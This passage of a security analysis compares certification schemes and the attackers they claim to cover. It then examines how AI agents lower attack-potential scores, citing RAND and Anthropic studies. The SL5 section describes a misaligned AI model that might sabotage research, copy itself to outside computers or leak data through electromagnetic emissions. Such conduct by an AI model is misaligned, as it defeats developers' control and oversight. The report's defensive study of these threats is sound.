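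The main weakness is that a module can meet every requirement and still fall to an attack that testers were not required to try. EUCLEAK, which reads a key from an Infineon chip's electromagnetic signals, is a documented case, and 808bits reports that FIPS-validated modules were among those affected. FIPS 140-2, in force for most of the years in which the flaw went unnoticed, lacked the requirements for non-invasive attacks that FIPS 140-3 introduced, so a laboratory could have followed the standard perfectly and still passed the module.

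Common Criteria laboratories missed the same flaw, so scoring attacks would not have guaranteed a better result. But more skilled evaluators could have found it under the existing Common Criteria rules. FIPS 140-2 did not require even skilled testers to look for such flaws, and adding that requirement took a new standard.

A mechanism that FIPS 140 requires can even cause a weakness. 808bits describes another YubiKey flaw, which came from the self-tests required by the standard and made the certified model weaker than the consumer model.

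## Finding the highest attacker that any scheme covers

The Common Criteria do not distinguish between attackers above High attack potential, and FIPS 140 does not tie its levels to attack potential. A buyer who fears a very powerful attacker therefore has to look at schemes that start from a description of one. The claim to test is that no scheme covers an attacker stronger than the best-resourced human organisation, and a single counterexample would refute it.

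### Attackers described in words

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the control systems that run factories, power stations and waterworks. It has four security levels, called IEC SL1 to SL4 below, and it describes the attacker at each level by means, resources, skills and motivation. The equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarises them as follows:

| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
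|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL1 | Non-intentional | Individual | No attack skills | Mistakes |
| IEC SL2 | Simple | Low (isolated individual) | Generic | Low |
| IEC SL3 | Sophisticated (attack) | Moderate (hacker group) | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
| IEC SL4 | Sophisticated (campaign) | Extended (multi-disciplinary teams) | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

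Schneider Electric also gives a typical attacker for each level, and by its own interpretation the attacker for IEC SL4 is "Nation State". The *Security Lifecycles whitepaper* from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, gives a more cautious definition of the top level as protection against deliberate violation by sophisticated means with "extended resources, IACS specific skills, and high motivation" (IACS are industrial automation and control systems). The definition doesn't mention states.

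The skills are the same at IEC SL3 and SL4, so the main differences between the two attackers are resources and motivation. Neither is quantified, so a team of twenty engineers and an agency of twenty thousand both have extended resources compared with a lone hacker.

A component's level is also separate from the plant's. According to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the plant's owner first assesses the risks and sets a target level for the whole system, while each component has its own capability level. Laboratories check a component's capability against a list of required functions, as they do under FIPS 140. IEC 62443 therefore describes the attacker separately from the mechanisms that laboratories test for, and relies on the judgement of the committee that wrote the list to connect the two.

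The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) has three assurance levels for certificates: basic, substantial and high. Prighter, a compliance company, reprints Article 52 of the law in its *Cybersecurity Certification Framework*. At the level "high", the evaluation must be intended to minimise the risk of "state-of-the-art cyberattacks" by "actors with significant skills and resources". For "substantial", the actors have "limited" skills and resources.

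Minimising a risk is a weaker promise than resisting an attack, and neither "significant" nor "extended" sets an upper limit. In practice, the EUCC's "high" label starts at Enhanced-Basic attackers, whose resources few people would call significant. The wording may change, because *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a European Commission proposal, would repeal and replace the Act.

### RAND's five attackers

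The most precise description of a very strong attacker comes from a report about protecting AI models. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) examined how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that contain its abilities. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies, and sorted attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

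| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
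| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access. RAND put them in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment. Attackers at OC4 and OC5 have state resources, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

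These classes measure operations rather than the organisations that run them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5. The budgets also leave out most of what a state has already spent. An agency that has spent 500,000 dollars developing a way into a web browser can reuse it in the next operation at little extra cost, so a billion dollars buys an agency more than it would buy a newcomer.

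ENISA expects certification testing of a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months. An OC4 operation can use a hundred people for a year, or 1,200 person-months, which is 400 times as much. An OC5 operation that lasts only two years has 24,000 person-months, 8,000 times as much. The evaluators' inside access narrows the gap but can hardly close it. The people in an OC5 operation may also know techniques that no evaluator has read about.

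OC5 has an upper limit because RAND defines each class as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team described. An operation with 5,000 people and five billion dollars is therefore outside the scale, although a large state might be able to mount one. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least 3.7 billion dollars to cyber operations in 2020, and that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Neither figure is for a single operation, but they suggest OC5 is somewhat below what the best-resourced organisation could do if it put everything into one target.

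### From attackers to security levels

RAND then defined five security levels, RAND SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the operational capacity with the same number. The researchers listed 38 attack methods, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each operational capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, the defence would first appear at RAND SL4. Eight of the methods were feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

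RAND SL5 requires an organisation to keep its weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use, and to supervise everyone who enters. It also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Even so, RAND words its claim for SL5 more cautiously than its claim for SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading institutions, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of their top-priority operations. The weaker wording reflects deep disagreement among the experts, some of whom thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

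These levels are a framework, not a certification. RAND describes the lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No accredited laboratory or certification body exists for them, so a company that announces it has reached RAND SL3 is giving its own opinion unless it has arranged an outside review.

In 2024 RAND also wrote that achieving SL5, where the adversary is still a state, was "currently not possible". But according to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), organisations could now use proven technologies to build SL5 data centres for running trained models. Such a centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which makes it unsuitable for most commercial services. RAND recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim is about what engineers could build, not about a centre that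 has survived an attack.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes SL5 as the highest of RAND's levels. In it, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national programme to make it possible to protect AI systems "even from the most capable nation states".

### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND SL5 into requirements that an AI company can follow. About a hundred people contribute to its technical work, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, uses the same attacker as RAND. That attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of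 up to a billion dollars.

Thiergart and colleagues also add a non-human attacker: a *misaligned* AI model, whose goals conflict with those of its developers. Such a model might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. They call this "a distinct form of insider threat" and expect defences against states to help with much of it, but their draft leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

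Some existing measures would hinder any thief. The weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves", and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is ten kilobytes a second (invented figures). Copying the whole model would take more than six years. The delay depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection, not on the thief's skill. The limit wouldn't stop a thief who found another way out, such as bribing an employee with access to the storage. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks partly to block another such route, since an advanced model might send hidden messages by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

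The draft does not clearly refute the claim, because it covers a new kind of attacker, a misaligned model, without specifying how capable that model is. A model with the skills of a good engineer would be a weaker opponent than an OC5 operation. RAND's five classes don't help rank the model, since they place insiders in OC3 on the assumption that an insider has access but little expertise. A model with an insider's access and more expertise than any state would not fit any of the classes.

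In *Security*, a talk given the year before to AI researchers and policymakers, the draft's lead author, Thiergart (2025), said that "we cannot contain ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and the strongest version of this attacker. She argued that no system specification could contain it indefinitely, but that strong containment could buy time to find better solutions. This is her personal view and not part of the standard, but it would be odd to read the draft as claiming to cover superintelligence when its lead author thinks nobody could honestly claim that.

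### What one certified component implies for the whole

Under the draft, a company can spread its protected network over several sites if it encrypts the traffic between them. It must use network encryptors whose cryptographic modules are validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher. No FIPS level specifies an attack potential, so the validation is no evidence that an encryptor would withstand an operation with a thousand specialists and a billion dollars.

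The whole system may be stronger than Level 3, because an attacker has to get past other defences too. The draft requires at least two encryptors from different suppliers, in series, at each connection, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of defeating each encryptor, and the two chances were independent, the chance of defeating both would be one in a hundred.

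The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the encryptors fail independently. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different companies producing the encryptors, but products from different companies can still contain the same chip or software library. The Infineon flaws affected products from many companies. If two encryptors shared such a flaw, the second would add almost no protection, and the chance of defeating both would return to nearly one in ten.

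The design also limits what an attacker would gain from breaking the link. The draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves in different buildings and requires large transfers of protected data to travel on encrypted physical media, so an attacker who reads the link should not obtain the full weights. But research code and plans may well cross it, and even a few pages of either can be valuable.

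Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether Level 3 is enough against the attacker they describe, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series. They consider encryptors with the US National Security Agency's Type 1 certification to be of a higher standard, but only governments and their contractors can get them.

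A system's designers can reasonably claim more for the whole than the certificates cover for the parts, but they have to support the claim with an argument about how the parts work together. No certificate provides that argument, and in this case no outside body has to check it, so the scheme that explicitly names the strongest attacker has some of the weakest independent evidence. For buildings, the draft makes the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority, and it lists whether that gives meaningful assurance as another open question.

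### The same attacker, a harder thing to protect

Weights are large files that a company can keep in one place, but an employee may be able to explain a technique for building a better model in conversation. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to such *algorithmic insights*, with five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. They kept the five operational capacities unchanged, so ISL5 covers the same OC5 attacker as the top level for weights, with the same cautious wording.

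The new levels add security measures but don't cover stronger attackers. The list of attack methods grows to 44, including six specific to insights, such as coaxing information out of employees in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. At ISL5, researchers work only in approved secure locations and accept travel restrictions, and nobody has access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The measures also include living quarters on site.

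An attacker class is also meaningless unless it is tied to a specific asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that aims for level 4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights. Its weights would then be defended against many state operations, but its insights only against lone professionals. A buyer who hears "level 4" should ask which asset it applies to.

This framework also includes AI as a route that attackers might use. An internal coding assistant may reveal restricted research to an employee who is not authorised to see it, or an outsider may tamper with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. In both cases the attacker is a person or an organisation from the existing scale.

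### Common Criteria wording that seems to go higher

The phrase "Beyond High" in the Common Criteria is the most tempting counterexample, but it rates attacks that no AVA_VAN step covers.

The smartcard rating "not practical" describes an attack that nobody can usefully complete, but it gives the attack only an ordinary High rating. It also assumes an ordinary attacker, so it doesn't rule out an attack by a state, which could seize a whole shipment of cards that a criminal could never quietly collect.

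The High band for smartcards has no upper end, and a certificate supports only the band's lower boundary. A card whose easiest known attack scores 60 might resist a very strong organisation, but its certificate would support no more than the certificate of a card that scores 31.

EAL7 covers the same attacker as EAL6, but supporters could argue that its formal specification helps against stronger ones. A mathematical proof about a design holds against every attacker, however intelligent, as long as the real product behaves as the proof assumes. If the proof shows that one program can never read another's memory, having more money won't help an attacker get around it while those assumptions hold. A strong attacker would therefore look for a way in through the assumptions. A proof about memory may leave out the chip's electromagnetic signals, and it usually doesn't cover whether administrators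 are honest. Under EAL7, such proofs count as evidence, but they don't extend the certificate to stronger attackers.

### Two older schemes

Before the Common Criteria, four European countries published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, in 1990 and revised them in 1991. Evaluators rated the strength of a product's critical mechanisms, such as its password check, as basic, medium or high. Basic meant protection against accidental subversion, and medium meant protection against attackers with limited opportunities or resources.

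For ITSEC's "high" rating, only attackers with a high level of expertise, opportunity and resources could defeat the mechanism, and the evaluators had to judge a successful attack to be beyond normal practicability. The first half of this definition allows that very capable attackers might succeed. The second half seems to rule this out, but how far it does depends on the meaning of "normal". An operation with a thousand experts is far from normal, but ITSEC gave no number that would settle whether the rating covered it. The rating's upper limit is therefore vague, but the definition does not include resistance to anything above a human organisation.

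The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, is the 1985 standard behind the Windows 2000 protection profile. Its classes ran from D, for products that failed to qualify for a higher class, to A1. A short passage titled "Beyond Class (A1)" followed A1.

The Orange Book's passage on "Beyond A1" systems was a research agenda. It described most of the improvements as beyond the technology of the time, and no product could obtain a "Beyond A1" rating. The improvements were mainly about assurance. For instance, developers would extend formal verification down to the source code and build the system in a trusted facility with trusted staff. Likewise, A1 required the same functions as the class below it, B3, but with better evidence that they worked. The Orange Book described some classes as resistant to penetration but did not specify how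 many people or how much money the attackers would have.

### A bound on computation

NIST's post-quantum categories come closest to refuting the claim. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to submit algorithms that would remain secure against quantum computers, which could break much of the public-key cryptography then in use. It defined five categories of strength, and each compares the computing resources needed to break the algorithm with those needed for a familiar task:

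- Category 1: finding a 128-bit AES key by search
- Category 2: finding two inputs with the same result in a 256-bit hash function
- Category 3: finding a 192-bit AES key by search
- Category 4: finding two inputs with the same result in a 384-bit hash function
- Category 5: finding a 256-bit AES key by search

The comparison applies to any attacker. NIST estimated that the search in Category 1 would take about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on a conventional computer, and the search in Category 5 about 2²⁷². Suppose an attacker could perform 10³⁰ of these operations every second, a hypothetical rate far beyond present computers. The first search would take about 350,000 years, and the second about 2 × 10⁴⁴ years. Judged by computing power alone, the Category 5 search is beyond any human organisation and even much stronger attackers.

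The claim would therefore be false if "attacker" meant only "a quantity of computation". But the categories don't account for the attacker's people, access or inventiveness, and they apply to an algorithm, not to the device that runs it. Roche got the YubiKey's key by measuring the device rather than by searching for the key, and a larger key would not have stopped him if the device had leaked it in the same way.

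The estimates also depend on the best known attack. SIKE, an algorithm that reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process, had a version intended for Category 1. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a mathematical shortcut that broke that version in about an hour on a single processor core. Nobody can express the difficulty of finding such a shortcut as a number of operations, so a category cannot rule out an attacker who is much better at mathematics than people are.

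NIST's categories are an exception for one resource. They show that a scheme can set a limit beyond human reach when it measures something that follows from arithmetic. The draft's limit on outgoing data also shows this to a lesser extent, but neither limit applies to an attacker who avoids the obstacle.

### Criteria that nobody outside can check

The NSA does not publish its full criteria for Type 1 equipment, and other governments also have secret requirements. Some of these could conceivably include a level for an attacker stronger than any state. They seem more likely to be designed around rival intelligence services, the main threat to government secrets, but outsiders cannot confirm this, so any claim about the highest attacker covered can only be about public schemes.

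### Comparing the top levels

| Scheme | Top level | Strongest attacker, in the scheme's own terms | Anything claimed above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | IEC SL4 | "Extended resources, IACS specific skills, and high motivation" | No; upper end unstated |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | High | "Actors with significant skills and resources" | No; upper end unstated |
| Common Criteria | AVA_VAN.5 | Attackers with High attack potential | No; "Beyond High" is outside the claim |
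| FIPS 140-3 | Level 4 | None for the level; hackers, political activists and economic competitors for the standard as a whole | No |
| ITSEC (superseded) | High | High expertise, opportunity and resources | No; upper end unstated |
| Orange Book (superseded) | A1 | No attacker with stated resources | No; "Beyond A1" was a research agenda |
| NIST post-quantum categories | Category 5 | None; the work of searching for a 256-bit AES key | Beyond human reach in computation only |
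| RAND levels for weights | RAND SL5 | 1,000 people years ahead of the public state of the art, with up to $1 billion | No; upper limit stated |
| RAND levels for insights | ISL5 | The same | No; upper limit stated |
| SL5 draft standard | One level | The same, plus misaligned AI of unstated ability | No; specific measures deferred |

Several of these schemes set no upper limit on the attacker they cover. IEC SL4, for example, refers to an attacker with "extended resources", which describes a budget of ten million dollars, but the wording also fits ten trillion. A salesman might argue that a product at SL4 is certified against both.

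A scheme covers a stronger attacker only if it describes that attacker and requires evidence that the attack would fail. A top level with no stated upper limit doesn't meet that condition, though the missing limit isn't evidence that a stronger attacker would succeed. If an open-ended top level covered every attacker, it would be a promise that nobody can break the product. The Common Criteria make no such promise, since they allow residual vulnerabilities.

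The original claim was slightly too broad because it ignored the secret criteria and the special case of computation, but it is still true that no public scheme in the table claims that a complete product or system resists an attacker stronger than the best-resourced human organisation. The strongest attacker that any of them describes in numbers is RAND's OC5, and against it RAND describes only a defence that could "plausibly be claimed" to work most of the time.

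## Rescoring a certificate when the attacker has AI

AI can make an attack easier in two ways, and so lower the rating of an unchanged product. Attackers can use machine learning to analyse measurements, for instance to extract a key from noisy recordings of a chip's power use, as laboratories have done for years. Attackers can also hand much of the work to an *AI agent*, a language model connected to software tools that plans steps, runs programs and reacts to the results with little supervision. Agents are newer and could affect more rows of the scoring table.

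### What AI changes in each factor

Under ENISA's smartcard rules, building an attack from a research paper is expert work, while a proficient attacker needs a ready-made procedure. An AI agent that turned the paper into such a procedure would let a proficient attacker do part of an expert's job. It would probably help less with operating specialized equipment. Evaluators can rate an attacker as an expert just for operating something like a focused ion beam, even if the attack is simple and well known.

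Agents can reduce elapsed time by speeding up the reading, programming and analysis and by working through the night, but they can't shorten a wait that the product imposes. The limit on wrong codes at the CEM's terminal, for example, slows an agent as much as a person.

AI may make a developer's design information unnecessary to an attacker, even though it doesn't change how well the developer protects it. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a set of slides by the chair of an industry group on attacks, leaves open whether evaluators should count reverse engineering as time when they rate software attacks. Reverse engineering means reconstructing a design from the finished product, and an attacker who can do it needs no inside knowledge. If an AI agent could do it in a day, the attack would score fewer points for both knowledge and time.

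Patches also give attackers information. Attackers use AI to compare a program with its patched version within minutes and look for new vulnerabilities, according to the abstract of *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), a talk that two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency were due to give at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome that autumn. Customers who put off a patch to keep the certified version therefore have less time before someone works out what the patch fixed.

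Software and chips differ most clearly on the access factor. Anyone who can download a program can make a thousand copies and crash them all at no cost, while an attacker with a laser needs physical cards and ruins most of them. Better analysis might let the attacker use fewer cards, but going from twenty to nine would lower the smartcard score by only 3 points, 1 in identification and 2 in exploitation.

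ENISA's definition of equipment includes cloud and online services, so an AI subscription can count as equipment. At less than 10,000 euros, it would presumably be standard equipment. By default, evaluators count only the highest class of equipment that an attack needs, so the subscription would add nothing to the score of an attack that already needs a laser workstation. A model that its developer shares only with selected customers is harder to classify, but the controls on its distribution arguably make it bespoke.

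### Software has few other points to lose

Suppose an expert needs three months to find and exploit a flaw in a certified database, and an agent later lets a proficient person do the same within a week. Both figures are invented. The attackers work on their own copy of the program with public information and an ordinary computer, so the general table gives these points:

| Factor | Expert without AI | Points | Proficient person with an agent | Points |
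|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to three months | 10 | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | | 4 |

The database can pass AVA_VAN.3 with 16 points but fails every step with 4. The lower expertise alone would reduce the total to 13, below the 14 that AVA_VAN.3 requires.

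Laboratories sometimes score software with the smartcard table, and the totals are low even without AI. O'Donoghue's example is an attack that combined four vulnerabilities to reach the protected area of a phone's processor. Each vulnerability would score 6 to 8 points for identification, since one expert could find it within a week or a month using one phone and standard equipment. Under the table's rules, expertise and equipment count once for the whole attack, so the chain of four might score about 11. Running the finished program could add 4, and the total of 15 would be too low for any rating. O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on such protected areas are rare, which suggests the score understates the difficulty. He thinks people use the smartcard method outside its intended scope because few alternatives exist.

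### The payment card with AI

The payment card that two specialists broke with a laser scored 36 points, 5 more than AVA_VAN.5 requires. In the next table, "proficient" means AI lets someone with ordinary training do the specialists' work. "Faster" means identification takes under a week instead of five weeks, and exploitation takes under a day instead of two weeks.

| What AI changes | Total | The card resists attackers up to | AVA_VAN.5 |
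|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | High | Pass |
| A proficient person can repeat the attack | 34 | High | Pass |
| A proficient person can develop the attack | 31 | High | Pass |
| Both phases are faster | 30 | Moderate | Fail |
| A proficient person can do both phases | 29 | Moderate | Fail |
| A proficient person can do both phases, and both are faster | 23 | Enhanced-Basic | Fail |

In the last case the card has dropped two levels and would also fail AVA_VAN.4. Unlike the database, it keeps a rating because its samples, equipment and knowledge still score 14 points.

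All these reductions are assumptions. A more cautious assumption is that an agent replaces the cryptographer, whose work is calculation, but not the hardware specialist. Identification would then need one expert instead of two, and the score would fall only to 34.

To justify the 29, an experiment would have to show that people with basic training and an AI agent can adapt a laser attack to a card with comparable protection, using a real workstation and with no expert present. A control group without AI would have to fail at the same task, because otherwise the success could not be attributed to AI. The experimenters would also have to test the second phase separately by giving the script to other proficient people and seeing whether they can extract a key from a fresh card.

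Justifying the score of 23 also requires a record of how the time was spent. If three of the original five weeks were spent preparing cards and scanning the chip, even instant analysis would leave three weeks of work. Identification would then score 3 points for time instead of 2, and the total would be 24. If exploitation also took three days instead of less than one, the total would be 25, which is Moderate.

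The classification of the AI model can matter as much as its abilities. If the first attackers need a restricted model and the evaluators class it as bespoke equipment, the identification score rises by 2 points. That brings the total from 29 to 31, and the card passes AVA_VAN.5. The card fails again when a comparable model goes on general sale.

### Experiments with people and with agents

RAND has tested the expertise assumption for software and got very different results a few months apart. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial commissioned by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Only half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude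 Opus 4.1.

AI made little measurable difference to whether participants completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, which was also not significant.

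If the payment-card attackers worked 2.2 times faster, the five weeks would become 16 days and the two weeks just over six days. The score would fall from 36 to 32, and the card would still pass. Applying a speed-up from software to laser work favors the attackers, so on this evidence alone the certificate looks fairly safe.

The trial may have underestimated what a determined attacker could get from the same models, because half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40 per cent needed three or more follow-ups.

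In the later study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting its models write and run programs, on the same challenges. Using two models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with programs that had stopped responding. The people in the earlier research had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

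Under the general table, an attack that a layman can complete within a day using public information, free access and standard equipment scores 0. For these challenges, the expertise required therefore fell below "proficient" to "layman", the lowest level.

The study has two limits. The runs were not all independent, because one model used progress that another model had left on the target. The targets were also undefended practice systems, built with weaknesses for people to find. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders. They cite the AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. The report suggests that models may soon do too well on the Institute's *cyber ranges* (simulated networks) for the ranges to be a useful test.

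The lack of defenders matters less for a product certificate than for a company's network, because an attacker can search a private copy of a certified database for flaws without being watched. The planted weaknesses are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a laboratory has already searched a certified product and the developer has fixed the flaws it found.

### Unknown flaws and real attackers

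Finding a previously unknown flaw is closer to what an attacker on a certified product has to do. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. It also says such models are approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

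These are a developer's claims about its own product. A total in the thousands also doesn't show how many of the flaws are in a certified TOE or how hard each one is to exploit. But a single flaw that scores below the threshold is enough to undermine a certificate.

In Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The most dangerous users differed from the others in how they organised the AI. One espionage group scored 100, although it used a similar range of techniques to many medium-risk accounts. It had built a system in which the model carried out much of the attack without waiting for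 instructions.

This fits badly with a table that awards points for the attacker's expertise, since a modestly skilled person with a well-built system might do more than an expert without one. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. The data are also limited because Anthropic chose accounts it had detailed information about and devised the score itself, and the score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded. Most users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious programs, and only 54 of the 832 used AI to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

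Most of this evidence is about weak attackers becoming stronger, and AI companies' safety policies have the same emphasis. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, finds that the companies typically watch for models that significantly help people with little expertise and models that can carry out a whole attack without a person. The companies generally don't set thresholds for what highly skilled and well-resourced groups could do with AI, which is a large omission for certificates at AVA_VAN.5.

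### Machine learning against chips

For chips, the evidence is mostly about machine learning used to analyse measurements. A team from BSI, the German certification body, used AI methods in contests at a leading conference on cryptographic hardware, taking first place in two disciplines in 2018 and winning overall in 2020. Because the team came from an agency that evaluates such chips, its wins show what specialists can do with machine learning, but they are weak evidence that machine learning can replace specialists.

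ENISA's rules already cover *profiled* attacks, in which the attacker first trains a model on a copy of the chip whose secrets are known, then uses the model on the target. Under the rules, such an attack is "not practical" if the attacker can obtain neither such a copy nor a sibling product to train on.

An *unprofiled* attack doesn't need the training copy. *Taking AI-Based Side-Channel Attacks to a New Dimension* reports a machine-learning method that significantly improves unprofiled attacks, and it comes with an easy-to-use software package. If the method works well on protected chips, a certificate that relied on the difficulty of getting a training copy would lose some of its support. The package could also lower the skill level needed for some of the work from expert to proficient under ENISA's definitions, because it would make the procedure available to anyone.

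The contests and the paper support a reduction in analysis time, but not the assumption that an agent can guide a proficient person through the whole laser attack. A model that analyses recordings doesn't prepare the chip, position the probe or decide what to try next.

### What certifiers have published

As of early October 2026, no certification body appears to have published guidance on how to score an attacker's AI assistance. Guidance exists on related subjects, and some of the titles are easy to misread as covering this one.

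The closest document is BSI's guide to evaluating resistance to side-channel attacks that use machine learning. According to BSI, the guide is part of AIS 46, a set of documents for evaluation and certification that also covers particular cryptographic methods. The guide covers machine learning as a way to analyse a chip's signals, so it leaves open how many points an AI agent should take off the score for expertise.

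ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", treats AI as the product under attack, not as the attacker's tool. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) explains that the project grew out of a proposed framework for evaluating the security of AI. Another draft, ISO/IEC 26160, adapts the Common Criteria for products with AI functions, according to ISO.

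Certifiers are discussing the question. The 2026 ICCC programme has more than a dozen sessions on AI, many of them about using AI in evaluations or evaluating products that contain it. The head of the Italian certification body was to lead a panel whose subjects included "calculation of attack potential", according to ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*. Another official from the same agency proposed in ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) that certification evolve rather than be replaced. O'Donoghue's slides from May 2026 list "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed for a software attack but assign it no points.

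Certifiers may have unpublished guidance. ENISA's public rules only outline each attack and refer readers to the certification bodies for details and examples of ratings. Eurosmart (2026) supports restricting access to such material, including attack catalogues, where security requires it. A developer may therefore learn during an evaluation how its certification body treats AI, while a buyer cannot find out.

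Without a common rule, two competent laboratories could give the same attack very different scores. One might assume that the payment-card attackers have no AI and arrive at 36. The other might make the most pessimistic assumptions in the table and arrive at 23.

### Does the scale adapt?

Defenders of the scale argue that it doesn't need a special rule for AI. The points rate the attack, so if a new tool makes the attack easier, evaluators should score it as carried out with that tool. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*, from a company that owns an evaluation laboratory, takes this view and says that the analysis "accounts for today's threat actors". It also says that AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities help moderately capable attackers, and gives this as a reason to value deeper evaluation.

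The smartcard rules partly support this argument. ENISA expects to revise its tables as computers become faster and tools become cheaper or easier to get. High-end graphics cards, which people use to train machine-learning models, already count as standard equipment, and the procedure for profiled attacks explicitly covers deep learning. Since laboratories have already adopted lasers and neural networks, they could presumably adopt AI agents too.

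Critics reply that the scoring depends on experts being scarce. In the smartcard table, an attack that needs an expert rather than a proficient attacker scores 3 more points in identification and 2 more in exploitation. If an agent can supply expert skill to anyone with a subscription, those points no longer measure an obstacle.

The table also has no good way to count many attempts at once. Suppose finding a flaw in a program takes a proficient person's agent 1,000 days of searching. In the general table, the attack scores 19 points for time and 3 for expertise, and the total of 22 is enough for the product to be able to pass AVA_VAN.4. If the person runs 1,000 agents and the work divides evenly, the search takes a day and the attack scores only the 3 points for expertise. Evaluators might count the agents as specialised equipment, as ENISA does with hundreds of PCs linked over the internet.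 That would add 4 points, but the product would still fail every AVA_VAN level with a total of 7.

A defender of the table could fairly answer that 7 is the right score, because a product is weak if somebody can find its flaw in a day. The disagreement is then about which tools evaluators should assume an attacker has. A thousand human searchers would also have finished in a day, but few attackers could recruit them, so laboratories could reasonably ignore the possibility. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fully autonomous systems could work continuously and on many targets at once. It leaves open whether to worry more about AI's help to one attacker or its combined effect on many novices.

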